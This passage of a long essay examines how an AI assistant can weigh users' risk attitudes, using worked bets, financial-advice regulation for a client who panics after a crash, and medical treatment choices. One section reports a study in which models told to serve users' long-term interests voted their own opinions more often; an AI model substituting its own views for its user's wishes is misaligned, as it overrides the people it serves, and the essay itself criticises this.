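Suppose the assistant has measured λ accurately and must now decide whether it counts. As before, the coin bet is worth +25 if loss aversion is an error and −37.5 if it is a value. If q is the probability that it is a value, the bet's expected worth is

25(1 − q) − 37.5q = 25 − 62.5q

This is positive only when q is below 0.4. An assistant that thought Ana and Bea equally likely to be its user would therefore decline. The earlier formula had the same form, but its π was a judgement about what should count, while q measures how unsure the assistant is about that judgement.

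For a fair coin that wins G dollars or loses L, the assistant should accept when

q < (G − L) / ((λ − 1)L)

With λ = 2.25 and $100 at stake, the threshold is 0.08 for a prize of $110 and 0.8 for a prize of $200. In effect, the assistant replaces λ with 1 + q(λ − 1). At q = 0.5 it behaves as if λ were 1.625, which is too cautious for Bea and too bold for Ana.

The calculation treats +25 and −37.5 as amounts on the same scale. Ana's choices can't establish that they are, because multiplying all her utilities by the same positive number leaves every choice unchanged. The −37.5 assumes that a dollar gained is worth the same to her as it would be to someone whose loss aversion is an error. Another option is to assume that a dollar lost is equally bad in both cases, which would mean that Ana cares less about gains. A third is to assume that the difference in utility between winning and losing this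 bet is the same in both cases.

| What is worth the same in both cases | The bet if loss aversion is a value | Accept if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| A dollar gained | −37.5 | 0.4 |
| The difference between winning and losing | −25 | 0.5 |
| A dollar lost | −16.7 | 0.6 |

In every row the bet is worth +25 if loss aversion is an error. An assistant with q = 0.45 should decline the bet according to the first row and accept it according to the other two. Ana's and Bea's bets don't reveal their feelings, so they can't support a defence of the first row on the grounds that the two would enjoy a windfall equally. The threshold of 0.4 is therefore justified only if the assumption about gains behind it is justified.

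Averaging also assumes that the assistant should be risk neutral about the possibility that it is mistaken. If it applied r(p) = p² to the two possibilities, it would accept only when (1 − q)² exceeded 0.6, which means q would have to be below about 0.23. The assistant also can't determine q from the person's behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

Asking avoids much of this. Suppose the user's answer would reveal for certain whether her loss aversion is a value, and use the scale in the first row. The assistant would then accept the bet only when it is worth +25 to her, so acting on the answer is worth 25(1 − q) on average. Compared with the best it could do without asking, the question is worth

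37.5q when q is below 0.4

25(1 − q) when q is above 0.4

That comes to $15 at the threshold, $12.50 at q = 0.5, and less than $2 at q = 0.05 or q = 0.95. If her answer were right only 80% of the time, its value at the threshold would fall from $15 to $9. An assistant that is nearly sure could reasonably skip the question for one small bet. But the same answer can guide every later bet. Over 40 bets like this one, a reliable answer at q = 0.5 is worth about $500, which easily justifies a few minutes of conversation at the start.

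If the friend won't wait until the assistant can ask the user, the assistant should decline the bet. A low q may be evidence that she would be better off with the bet, but the assistant still wouldn't have her permission to stake her money.

### Models with risk attitudes of their own

When neither a rule nor the user decides how much risk to take, a language model still has to choose. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had 100 people and six models released in 2025 do three tasks: flying a drone through wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. Each participant chose how to act and rated the danger from 0 to 100. Comparing actions at the same danger rating separates a bold model from one that has misjudged the danger.

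Most of the models gave similar ratings and choices when the same situation was repeated. The order of the six models from cautious to bold was the same in the medical and investment tasks. Grok 4 was the most cautious in both, but the boldest in the drone task. Sun and colleagues obtained perfect agreement across all three tasks only by leaving Grok 4 out. Because they did so after seeing the results, and only five models remained, this agreement is weak evidence that risk-taking is a general trait. Grok 4's reversal suggests that a developer should test an assistant's risk-taking separately in each area where it will act.

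The models' tendencies also covered only a narrow part of the human range, so an assistant that relied on them would treat very cautious and very bold users much alike. Instructions may not fully correct this. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026), a position paper on AI systems that shop for people, cites research in which models had particular trouble following uncommon preferences. So an assistant could serve an unusually loss-averse user badly even after she had described herself accurately.

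### Serving stated wishes or long-term interests

A developer could tell the assistant to judge what is best for the user in the long run. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, studied how such an instruction affects votes about public policy. They borrowed political theory's distinction between a delegate, who votes as the people he represents would, and a trustee, who uses his own judgement about their interests.

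GPT-4o first invented 100 American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off each would be after a yes or a no vote. In some versions, it made separate estimates for six five-year periods, and the researchers combined them with different weights on the long term.

On contested questions such as immigration and the minimum wage, the models voted more in line with their own opinions when serving long-term interests. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own view 57% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 72% when it acted as a trustee giving heavy weight to the long term. For GPT-4o the figures were 63% and 83%. Averaged over the models, agreement rose from 19% to nearly 62% for votes cast on behalf of invented Republicans, but fell from 92% to 86% for invented Democrats.

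When acting as trustees, most of the models moved closer to the experts on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination. Fulay and colleagues count this as a possible benefit. But every model already agreed with the experts on those questions when asked for its own opinion, so the experiment can't show whether the models reasoned better about people's interests or voted their own views more often.

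The voters were invented and none of the questions concerned attitudes to risk, so the results apply to the coin bet only by analogy. But whether Ana's loss aversion is an error is also contested. A model told to serve her long-term interests might accept the bet because its training favoured the view that loss aversion is a bias, and then describe its choice as what is best for her. If a developer wants an assistant to make this kind of judgement, the user should know about it and be able to turn it off.

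### When the user's preferences settle nothing

An assistant can ask about a gap in its instructions only if it detects the gap. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models lists of preferences and asked questions, only some of which could be answered from the lists. For example, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, it follows that she prefers A to C. But if she prefers A to both B and C, nothing follows about her preference between B and C.

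The models did much worse when the correct response was that the lists didn't determine an answer, and in several settings they almost never gave that response. In one test they compared two bundles, neither of which was better item by item. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the single most preferred item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained twenty. Their responses seldom mentioned that this choice relied on an assumption.

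Offering "not enough information" as one of several possible answers helped, but on one kind of question it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer even when the preferences provided enough information. An assistant with the same tendency would keep asking its user about things she had already told it.

Hosseini and colleagues didn't test risky choices, but the same gap can easily arise with them. Suppose Cora's answers show that she considers her λ part of her values, but show only that it is between 1.2 and 2. If she could lose $100 on a fair coin flip, she should accept the bet for a prize of $250 and refuse it for a prize of $110, whatever her exact λ. Her answers don't determine whether she should accept it for $150. A developer could have ordinary software make this comparison before the language model recommends anything, and have the assistant ask Cora only about prizes between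 $120 and $200.

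## Financial advisers and clients who fear losses

Regulators have rules for people who recommend investments, and these may also cover an assistant that looks after someone's savings. Suppose Dora is thirty years from retirement and has $80,000 in a share fund. Prices fall by 25%, leaving her with $60,000, and she tells her assistant to sell everything and put the money in a savings account. She has also said that she wants to retire with $140,000 in today's money, and the savings account won't grow to that amount unless she saves more.

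### What an adviser owes a client

In 2019 the SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted Regulation Best Interest for brokers who make recommendations to ordinary customers. The current text (eCFR, *Regulation best interest*) requires a broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest, given her investment profile. The profile includes her age, financial situation, objectives, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. The rule doesn't rank these factors, so it doesn't settle whether Dora's target or her fear of losses should come first.

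FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has the same list in an older rule, *2111. Suitability*. The rule adds that the importance of each factor can vary with the facts of the case. It no longer covers recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, but FINRA's guidance on it is still useful because it explains terms that both rules use.

Investment advisers owe their clients more than brokers do. The SEC says that an adviser must "adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends", and that this duty generally includes monitoring and advice throughout the relationship. A broker's duty applies when he makes a recommendation, which the SEC judges by what was reasonable at the time. A broker who recommends that a cautious client put savings into a very risky investment therefore can't defend the recommendation by pointing to a profit.

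The client's profile includes her risk tolerance alongside her objectives, and the adviser has to take both into account. This counts against reading the phrase about adopting the client's ends as an invitation to means paternalism. Neither American rule requires the adviser to judge whether a client's risk tolerance is rational.

In the European Union, the MiFID II directive requires firms to recommend only suitable investments. Mondaq's *ESMA publishes final guidelines on appropriateness and execution-only requirements under MiFID II* summarises two parts of the test: the investment must meet the client's objectives, including her risk tolerance, and she must be able to bear the risks financially. The United Kingdom's more broadly worded Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and support them in pursuing their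 financial objectives. This duty gives a British firm a reason to tell Dora what selling could do to her retirement, but it doesn't specify whether a good outcome for her is more money or fewer frightening years.

### Willingness and capacity

Willingness to take risk is how much a person is prepared to lose for the chance of a better return, while capacity is how much she could lose and still pay for what she needs. Dora has a secure job and thirty years to rebuild her savings, so her capacity is fairly high even though her willingness has collapsed. If a neighbour has $60,000 in the same fund and needs $50,000 of it for a house next spring, he can't afford a fall of more than about 17%, however willing he is to take risk.

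American guidance combines the two. FINRA describes risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for greater potential returns. A single score based on that description could class both Dora and her neighbour as moderate, though the fund may suit only one of them. The European test assesses ability and willingness separately, and an investment has to pass on both, so in effect the lower limit applies. Low capacity can therefore rule out a risky fund for a bold client, but high capacity doesn't oblige a timid client to buy one.

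FINRA's guidance similarly says that customers with many years ahead of them can often wait for markets to recover, but that some of them don't want the risk. Dora's thirty years are therefore only a reason for her to consider holding shares.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA)'s *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) give detailed advice on measuring a client's willingness to take risk. Firms should ask what loss she would accept over a given period, on one investment or on her whole portfolio, rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk. They could also use graphs or concrete figures to ask how she would react to a fall. These questions are better than a vague one, but an answer given in a calm year is still a prediction. Dora may have said sincerely that she would sit through a 25% fall.

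### When caution defeats the goal

Suppose that, after inflation, the share fund gains 25% or loses 15% each year with equal probability, and the savings account earns 1%. If Dora keeps her $60,000 in the fund for thirty years, the median result is about $149,000, and she has a 57% chance of reaching her $140,000 target. If she sells and stays in the savings account, she will have about $81,000. The fund has a 29% chance of doing worse than that, so holding it for thirty years doesn't make it safe.

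ESMA gives almost exactly this situation, a prudent risk profile combined with ambitious objectives, as an example of contradictory answers from a client. The firm should contact the client to resolve the contradiction. An online questionnaire could alert her that her answers seem inconsistent and suggest that she reconsider them. When a customer's objectives appear inconsistent, FINRA tells brokers to clarify what the customer intends and, if necessary, reconcile the objectives or decide how to handle the difference. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* mentions inconsistent objectives as a sign that the adviser may need more information. In this guidance, all three regulators send the adviser back to the client, and none says whether the caution or the goal should change.

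Leaving that open seems right. Dora could resolve the conflict by accepting more risk, but she could also lower her target or retire later. If she put another $1,700 a year into the savings account, she would reach $140,000 without owning any shares. An adviser who treats her caution as the mistake overlooks these options. Some people would rather save an extra $1,700 a year than worry about share prices.

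European law goes further and limits what an adviser can do if he is convinced that a client's caution is a bias. ESMA's guidelines let a client adapt her sustainability preferences for a single recommendation. On every other criterion, including risk tolerance, a product that doesn't fit her profile "shall not be recommended". Unless Dora's profile really did allow for that much risk, a firm would seem to break this rule if it recommended the share fund because it had used prospect theory to correct her preferences for bias, so it would have to persuade her first.

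Persuasion may not serve the client, since a firm may earn more from the riskier product. ESMA wants firms to guard against inducing a client to update her profile just to make an unsuitable investment appear suitable. It suggests checking for profiles that change often, or in the days before a recommended purchase. The same check would be useful after a crash, when the client may be the one who wants the change. If Dora now describes herself as very cautious, she may have learned something about herself, or she may feel differently in three months. An assistant could record the new answer with its date, act on it for new purchases, and ask again later.

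### How often the client looks

Loss aversion doesn't automatically explain an order like Dora's. Suppose her λ is 2.25, her basic utility is linear, and she measures gains and losses from the $60,000 she has now. The table shows what the two options are worth to her if she counts gains and losses only at the end of each period.

| Time until she counts | Share fund | Savings account |
|---|---|---|
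| 1 year | −2,625 | +600 |
| 2 years | +947 | +1,206 |
| 3 years | +3,115 | +1,818 |
| 30 years | about +194,000 | about +20,900 |

If she looks only one or two years ahead, she prefers the savings account, but from three years she prefers the fund. In 1995 the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler named this combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation "myopic loss aversion", and proposed that it explains why investors demand such high returns on shares. The reasoning is the same as in Samuelson's bet. However, with these returns, a client whose λ is below about 1.53 would keep the fund even if she counted her gains and losses once a year.

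The table doesn't explain why Dora waited for a crash to sell. Someone with these attitudes who judged the fund one year at a time would never have bought it. If she still measured from the $80,000 she had before the fall, she would now prefer to hold, as Ana did when she measured her share from its peak. So something else has probably changed. She may have started checking her account every morning, come to expect further falls, or discovered that she minds losses more than she thought. The assistant can ask her about each possibility, and each calls for different help.

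If she has been checking too often, the AI could offer a summary every year or every three years. This might keep her invested without changing her λ, but it isn't neutral, because it favours staying invested. If, like Bea, she cares only about how much she ends up with, frequent reports mainly cause her trouble. But if, like Ana, she minds each losing year, those years still matter to her when a summary hides them, and they will make up about half of her thirty years. She should choose the schedule and be able to look whenever she likes.

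American guidance already lets a client choose narrow bracketing, which means judging each investment by itself. According to FINRA, a broker who knows a customer's whole portfolio may judge a recommendation by how it fits with the rest, but only if the customer agrees and does not want each investment to match her risk tolerance individually. The adviser can still show a client what narrow bracketing costs her.

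### What to do with the order

A broker in the United States who simply carries out a client's order to sell takes little regulatory risk. IRI's *Overview of Reg BI* (2022), a guide from an industry association, explains that the regulation doesn't require a broker to refuse an order that goes against his recommendation and doesn't cover transactions that the customer initiates. National Law Review interprets the regulation the same way. The SEC is a little more guarded, listing such orders among practices that the regulation neither prohibits in themselves nor automatically approves.

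Selling immediately respects Dora's authority over her money, and is right if she knows what she is giving up. It fails her if she has forgotten her goal or thinks she can easily buy back in at the bottom. How much a mistake costs her depends heavily on whether and when she returns to the fund. If she returns after a year, the sale lowers her average result at retirement by about 4%, and there is an even chance that she will have avoided a loss. If she never returns, the average falls from about $259,000 to $81,000.

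European firms that carry out orders without giving advice may have to warn clients too. According to Structured Retail Products' *Mifid 2*, the firm must ask about the client's knowledge and experience and warn her if the product or service seems inappropriate. That test could miss Dora's problem, since someone can understand shares well and still abandon her retirement plan in a panic.

A more useful warning would give Dora the figures above, including the 29% chance that holding the fund turns out worse. It should also mention the extra $1,700 a year, so that selling doesn't look like giving up on the $140,000. But the wording has legal consequences. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a compliance guide for small firms, explains that a message is more likely to count as a recommendation if it is tailored to the individual and could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action".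 "Shares have historically returned more than cash" is general information, while "You should keep your fund" is advice to hold, which has to be in her best interest. Under ESMA's guidelines, advice not to sell must also be suitable for the client.

Having the client tick a box wouldn't make her responsible for deciding whether an investment is suitable. ESMA tells firms not to give clients the impression that they make that decision, and not to make them confirm that an investment is suitable.

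The assistant can ask the client to wait two days, and explain that her panic might pass, but it should sell if she says no. None of the provisions described here gives an adviser a general power to delay a competent client's order because he thinks she is frightened. If the fund drops another 3% while the assistant waits, she loses $1,800 that she had tried to protect, and she would have good reason to be angry. If the assistant invents a technical excuse for the delay, it also deceives her.

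When Dora opened the account, she could have agreed to a rule that after any fall of more than 20%, the assistant would wait 48 hours before selling more than a quarter of her fund. It would show her the figures, remind her what she had said about such a fall, and ask whether anything in her life had changed. She could cancel the wait by confirming the order twice.

This seems the best of the four responses, because it gives the assistant permission to slow her down that it otherwise lacks. It also builds on existing practice, since ESMA already encourages firms to ask how a client would react to a fall. The rule shouldn't lock her in for long, because she made it without knowing what the crash would be like or what else would be happening to her, so the assistant sells if she cancels the wait.

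If the firm agreed to watch Dora's account, it would take on more duties. Regulation Best Interest doesn't normally require a broker to monitor a customer's investments. But if he has agreed to review them every quarter, under the SEC's guide even silence after a review counts as a recommendation to hold. An assistant that promised to monitor the fund through the crash and then said nothing would have advised Dora to keep it.

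### When selling is sound

Dora may have a good reason to sell that she hasn't mentioned. If she has just lost her job, her capacity to bear losses has fallen along with the market, and she may need the money before prices recover. ESMA's list of relevant circumstances includes job security, a new child, and a future commitment such as buying a house. In such cases the assistant should find out how much she needs. Selling $20,000 to cover eight months of expenses would protect her from having to sell at a worse price later, and would leave the other $40,000 in the fund.

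If she also has $10,000 of credit-card debt at 18%, paying it off saves her $1,800 in interest over a year. The same money in the share fund earns $500 on average and might lose $1,500. An adviser doesn't need a theory of risk to see that selling part of the fund to pay off the debt is better.

The fund may have been a bad choice. If it holds shares in only a few companies, she can reduce her risk by moving to a broader fund, without giving up the average return on shares. The crash would then have drawn attention to an existing mistake, and talking her out of selling would leave that mistake in place. European firms that advise a client to switch investments must be able to show that the expected benefits exceed the costs, including any cost of leaving the old investment.

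The hardest case is a client who understands the figures and has no urgent need for the money, but wants to sell because she can't bear the losses and lies awake worrying. The crash has given her experience that she lacked when she filled in the questionnaire, so even if it has also impaired her judgement, the answer she gave when calm isn't obviously the truer one. If she still wants to sell after a pause she has agreed to, the assistant should help her do so, and then work out with her how much more she needs to save. It could suggest selling only half, which would leave $30,000 in the fund and reduce her loss there in a bad year from $9,000 to $4,500.

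### When software gives the advice

ESMA's guidelines define robo-advice as investment advice or portfolio management that a firm provides, wholly or partly, through an automated or semi-automated system that clients use. A language model that recommends funds for an investment firm fits this definition. The firm has to explain how far humans are involved and tell clients that their answers directly affect what the system recommends. It must also test its algorithms, keep records of changes, and be able to detect errors and suspend the advice if necessary.

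Some of these duties are harder to meet with a language model than with the fixed rules of an older robo-adviser. ESMA expects the staff who define an automated tool to understand the rationale and rules behind its algorithms and to be able to review its advice. A firm can print out a rule that moves clients over 60 into bonds, but it can't print out the rules of a language model, which might answer Dora differently if she writes "I'm scared" instead of "please sell". The firm could let ordinary software, rather than the model, decide which funds fit her profile.

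The guidelines are also relevant when an assistant knows little about a client. ESMA says that tools that sort clients into broad classes are not fit for purpose, which casts doubt on the five risk classes that Clatterbuck and colleagues proposed. FINRA doesn't allow brokers to make assumptions about facts that a customer declines to provide. Such assumptions are a particular concern with language models, given the effects of gender and country that Chawla and colleagues found.

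When couples or other groups can't agree on their objectives, ESMA recommends that the firm adopt the most conservative ones or decline to advise, which is close to Buchak's cautious default. It adds that averaging the members' knowledge and competence would probably not be in their best interests. For individuals, the SEC's staff suggest that an adviser who lacks enough information should generally make no recommendation until he has it.

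American law regulates AI financial advice mainly by regulating the firm that offers it. Regulation Best Interest, as in force in August 2026, doesn't mention AI and places its duties on brokers, dealers and the people who work for them. A broker who has a language model write his recommendations is still making them, so the rule applies, and neither he nor his customer can waive it. But the rule doesn't name a technology company whose general-purpose chatbot tells Dora to sell. Whether such a company has become an investment adviser, with the duties that follow, is a separate legal question. Dora could therefore get the same advice from a broker's AI assistant and a general-purpose chatbot, but have the protection of the best-interest rule only when she uses the broker's.

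## Patients' attitudes to risk in medical decisions

Surgery may give a patient with operable lung cancer a better chance of being alive in five years, but the operation could kill her. Radiation avoids that danger. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found that they strongly disliked any risk of dying at once. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival data, they found that radiation was the better treatment for several of the patients.

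### Surgery or radiation

In interviews of this kind, the analyst asks the patient to choose between a guaranteed number of years of life and an even chance of living much longer or dying immediately. Her answers show how much utility she attaches to different lengths of life, and the analyst uses these utilities to compare the treatments.

Suppose Edith has lung cancer and faces these simplified prospects.

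| | Dies at once | Lives 2 years | Lives 10 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4.2 years |
| Radiation | 0% | 80% | 20% | 3.6 years |

Surgery has the higher average and the higher five-year survival rate, 30% against 20%. Let dying at once have a utility of 0, ten years a utility of 1, and two years a utility of v. The expected utilities are

Surgery: 0.60v + 0.30

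Radiation: 0.80v + 0.20

Radiation is better for Edith if v is above 0.5, that is, if she would rather have two years for certain than an even chance of ten years or immediate death. If v is 0.6, for example, radiation is worth 0.68 and surgery 0.66.

If every year counted the same to her, v would be only 0.2 and she should have the operation. Her v might be higher because the next two years matter most to her, for example if her daughter is still at school. Or she may value all ten years equally but refuse to risk them on an operation, which would be pure risk aversion. The calculation works in both cases because it is only meant to reproduce her preference. An assistant would have to know which reason was hers before it could correct her attitude to risk.

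Her answers may also depend on how the question is posed. Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, suspected that people look more cautious when a gamble carries a 50% chance of dying immediately than when it carries a 50% chance of dying in a week. Someone whose religion forbids suicide might reject the first gamble on principle but accept an operation. A patient who thinks death in surgery is quick and dignified cannot express that when the questions mention only years of life. Bursztajn and Hamm also warned that fear and denial soon after a diagnosis could push the answers in either direction, and recommended a supportive interview alongside the gambles.

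Other patients have been much bolder than those in the 1978 study. Powell (2015) reported that lung cancer patients would accept a high risk of dying from surgery. Many saw no alternative, wanted to be rid of the cancer, and did not believe the bad outcomes would happen to them. Their decisions seemed to depend little on how well they understood the risks, so their boldness is weak evidence of a considered attitude to risk.

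Darius Lakdawalla and colleagues surveyed 150 cancer patients, and 77% preferred a gamble with equal chances of three extra years and no extra time to a certain 18 extra months (Medical Xpress, 2012). Both options add 18 months on average, so these patients were seeking risk. This may be because they compared every result with the long life they had expected before the diagnosis. All the results would then be losses, and people often gamble when they face only losses, as they did in the disease problem. An assistant therefore can't assume that serious illness makes people cautious.

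It also needs current survival figures. *Surgery Versus Radiation for Stage 1A NSCLC in Nonagenarians* compared treatments for early lung cancer in people aged 90 and over. After one year, 86.9% of the surgery patients and 82.7% of the radiation patients were alive. After five years, the figures were 38.3% and 23.2%. The one-year figures don't show how many patients died in the first weeks, and doctors may have operated on the healthier patients. But if surgery already gives a higher chance of survival at one year, a patient needs a stronger aversion to immediate death to be better off with radiation.

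### Survival and mortality figures

Doctors can describe the same operation as one that 90% of patients survive or one that 10% die from. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) gave such descriptions to three populations and found that surgery was substantially more attractive relative to radiation when the figures gave the chance of living rather than dying. According to *Puzzle*, an exercise on a statistics teaching site, 84% of physicians chose surgery when told that the one-month survival rate was 90%, and 50% chose it when told that the mortality rate was 10%. The exercise doesn't name the experiment, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

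McNeil and colleagues' 1982 experiment also found that surgery appealed more when they named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chances of surviving for different periods. These two effects may not be errors because, unlike the change from chances of living to chances of dying, both changes altered the information that patients received. A patient can infer from the word "surgery" that she would face scars, anaesthetics and recovery. Life expectancy omits details that a patient might want. Edith couldn't learn from an average of 4.2 years that she has a 10% chance of dying at once.

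As in the disease problem, an assistant can state both numbers. It could tell Edith that out of 100 patients like her, 90 live through the operation and 10 die, and then give both numbers for later years. Framing could still affect her decision, but this keeps the assistant from giving only the numbers that support its recommendation.

In *Five year survival rates can mislead*, Gigerenzer and Wegwarth (2013) warned doctors that these rates can mislead even people who read them correctly. Suppose a woman will die of cancer at 75 whatever anyone does. If her doctors find the cancer at 72, she dies within five years of diagnosis. If screening finds it at 68, she counts as a five-year survivor, though she lives no longer. The rate can therefore make a useless screening test look lifesaving. The problem is smaller when an assistant compares two treatments for patients at the same stage.

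### Two ways to value a state of health

Patients care about more than length of life. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) asked 37 healthy firefighters and executives about cancer of the larynx, for which radiation preserves nearly normal speech but gives a lower chance of survival than surgery. They calculated that about 20% would choose radiation to keep their voices. To compare such treatments, analysts need to assign a numerical value to life in poor health.

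Family Practice Notebook outlines two standard methods for valuing a patient's state of health. In the standard gamble, a patient chooses between living in her present state and a treatment that will either cure her or kill her. The analyst varies the chances until the patient finds the two options equally good, and the chance of cure at that point is the value of her present state. In the time trade-off, the patient says how many years in perfect health would be as good as, for example, ten years in her present state. If she says eight, the value is 0.8.

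Suppose Fay has chronic back pain, and a year with the pain is worth 0.8 of a healthy year to her. All years count equally, her λ is 2.25, and she doesn't weight probabilities or feel loss aversion when she trades years. The time trade-off gives 0.8. In the standard gamble, her reference point is her present state, so a cure is a gain of 0.2 and death is a loss of 0.8. She is indifferent when

0.2p = 2.25 × 0.8(1 − p)

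which gives p = 0.9. One method values her health at 0.8 and the other at 0.9, even though nothing about her pain has changed. This is the kind of discrepancy that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker wanted to correct.

The time trade-off can also distort the result. If Fay valued nearer years more, so that the utility of a lifespan rose with its square root, she would accept 6.4 healthy years in place of ten with pain. The method would then give 0.64, which makes her pain seem worse than it is. Reluctance to give up any years of life would push the figure up again.

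The right number depends on what the assistant uses it for. If the assistant is measuring how much the pain reduces the quality of Fay's days, 0.8 is correct. But suppose she is considering an operation that cures 85% of patients and kills 15%. The operation is worth 0.85 on average, so it looks better than her present state if that state is valued at 0.8, but worse if it is valued at 0.9. The 0.9 matches Fay's own choice, since she would refuse any operation with more than a 10% risk of death. If her loss aversion is part of what she values, correcting the standard gamble for it removes the information the assistant needs.

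An assistant can also count a patient's caution twice. Values from the standard gamble already include her attitude to risk, so an assistant that uses them to compare treatments should not apply a separate penalty for risk.

Guidelines usually have to rely on averages. Suppose 90 out of 100 patients with Fay's condition would accept up to a 20% risk of death for a cure, and the other ten, like Fay, would accept no more than 10%. The average limit is 19%, so a guideline might reasonably recommend the operation, which has a 15% risk. That would be good advice for all but the ten. An assistant can start from the guideline, but it should tell Fay the risk and ask what she would accept before calling the operation her best choice. Because her limit differs from the average, the assistant has reason to check that she understands the figures, but if she does, it shouldn't overrule her for being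 unusual.

### What doctors must tell patients

British law already protects patients who weigh risks differently from their doctors. In the UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, sued over injuries her son suffered at birth. According to Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, her doctor had not mentioned a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, a serious complication in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during delivery. The doctor didn't mention it because most women who heard about the risk chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was against their interests.

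The court held that she should have been told. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, doctors must take reasonable care that patients know about the material risks of a treatment and about sensible alternatives to it. A risk is material if most sensible people in the patient's position would probably think it important, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The court added that percentages alone cannot settle whether a risk is significant, and that doctors have to talk with their patients to advise them properly. Doctors may withhold information in exceptional cases to protect a patient's health, but the court warned against abusing that exception.

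By staying silent, rather than overruling a choice, the doctor in this case had made sure that her patient would not make the cautious choice that other women made. An assistant could do the same to Fay by leaving out a risk it expects her to take too seriously. A rule such as "mention only complications above 1%" would also fail the court's test. If Fay is a singer, a very small risk to her vocal cords may matter more to her than a large risk of a scar. An assistant that knows this could tell her doctor, with her permission, so that he discusses the risk with her.

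### Whose attitude to risk should guide treatment

Disclosure lets a patient apply her own attitude to risk, but doctors still make many judgements for patients. In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) asks whose attitude to risk doctors should use in these judgements. He imagines a patient who has either "examplitis", which is mostly harmless, or "caseopathy", which is severely disabling. A treatment cures caseopathy but has unpleasant side effects in everyone who takes it.

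Suppose the chance of caseopathy is 20%, and that good health is worth 1, untreated caseopathy 0, and life with the treatment's side effects 0.75. Withholding treatment is worth 0.8 on average, which is more than 0.75, so a risk-neutral doctor would withhold it. With Buchak's formula and r(p) = p², withholding is worth only 0.64, so a cautious patient would want the treatment.

Makins argues that doctors should defer to a patient's attitude to risk for the same two reasons they already defer to her about how good or bad the possible outcomes are. The first is autonomy. Even when a doctor has to choose for a patient, he can respect her by choosing as she would, and her choice would depend partly on her attitude to risk. The second is beneficence, the duty to promote her well-being. If well-being consists in getting what one prefers, a patient who prefers less risk is better off with less of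 it. If her preferences are only evidence of what is good for her, they are still good evidence when they concern risk.

Makins considers two objections to the idea that doctors should copy their patients' attitudes to risk. The first draws on Buchak's view that an attitude to risk is a way of pursuing one's ends, not a desire. Such an attitude may therefore be like a habit of deciding quickly or making lists, which nobody expects a doctor to copy. The second is that some people dislike their own attitudes. If a man always plays safe with his health but wishes he were braver, copying his caution hardly seems respectful.

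Makins answers both by saying that doctors should defer to the attitude a patient endorses on reflection. Even if a patient's caution isn't itself a desire, she can want to be cautious or want not to be. Ana, who stands by her loss aversion, and Bea, who doesn't, differ in this way. Makins leaves open whether doctors should follow attitudes that are irrational.

Critics replied that doctors would struggle to find out what patients think about their own attitudes, especially when the patients had never considered them. Some asked why reflection should stop at the second level, since a person could also have a view about her wish to be braver. They also argued that the refinement is more paternalistic than it looks, because it lets a doctor disregard any preference that the patient has not examined. This last criticism seems the strongest. An assistant could answer it by assuming that a patient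 endorses her attitude unless she says otherwise, so that Fay's refusal would be respected even if she had never examined the attitude behind it.

*Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023) points out that British law and the General Medical Council require shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient discuss the options and the patient consents to any treatment. But the doctor first has to decide which options are reasonable enough to discuss. The patient's attitude to risk should probably affect that decision to some extent, though it can't make a useless treatment reasonable. If a doctor drops an option because most people would find it too risky, a patient willing to take that risk never learns that she could have had it.

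*Autonomy requires more curiosity less deference to risk* accepts that exploring patients' attitudes to risk seems at first to promote autonomy, but calls for doctors to be more curious and less deferential. A doctor can be both curious and deferential, because asking why Edith fears the operation may reveal a false belief he can correct or a reason he should follow. In *Defending deference*, Makins (2023) addressed two common themes in the replies: whether he had deferred to patients too much or too little, and how doctors could learn patients' attitudes.

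Doctors who don't ask about a patient's attitude to risk may rely on their own. Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou (2018), in *Comparing GPs’ risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients’*, surveyed 1,568 French general practitioners, who said they were less willing to take risks with their patients' health than with their own. The doctors rated their willingness on a scale from 0 to 10, so the survey doesn't show how they acted in practice. But if their decisions reflect this extra caution, an assistant that learned from them could apply the same caution to patients who don't share it.

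*Risk-taking attitudes and their association with process and outcomes of cardiac care* found that heart patients who were inclined to take risks were more likely to have bypass surgery and did not have worse survival over 7.5 years. The analysis was exploratory and could not show whether following their attitudes helped or harmed them.

### Patients who cannot decide

A patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia can't say what risks she would take. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards for the people who decide for her, and her preferences matter under both. Substituted judgment means choosing as she would have chosen, while the best-interests standard means choosing what best promotes her overall well-being.

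Relatives often misjudge which treatment a patient would want. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which they were wrong about a third of the time. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports that when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives do only slightly better than chance, even in ideal research conditions. Many also find responsibility for the decision very distressing.

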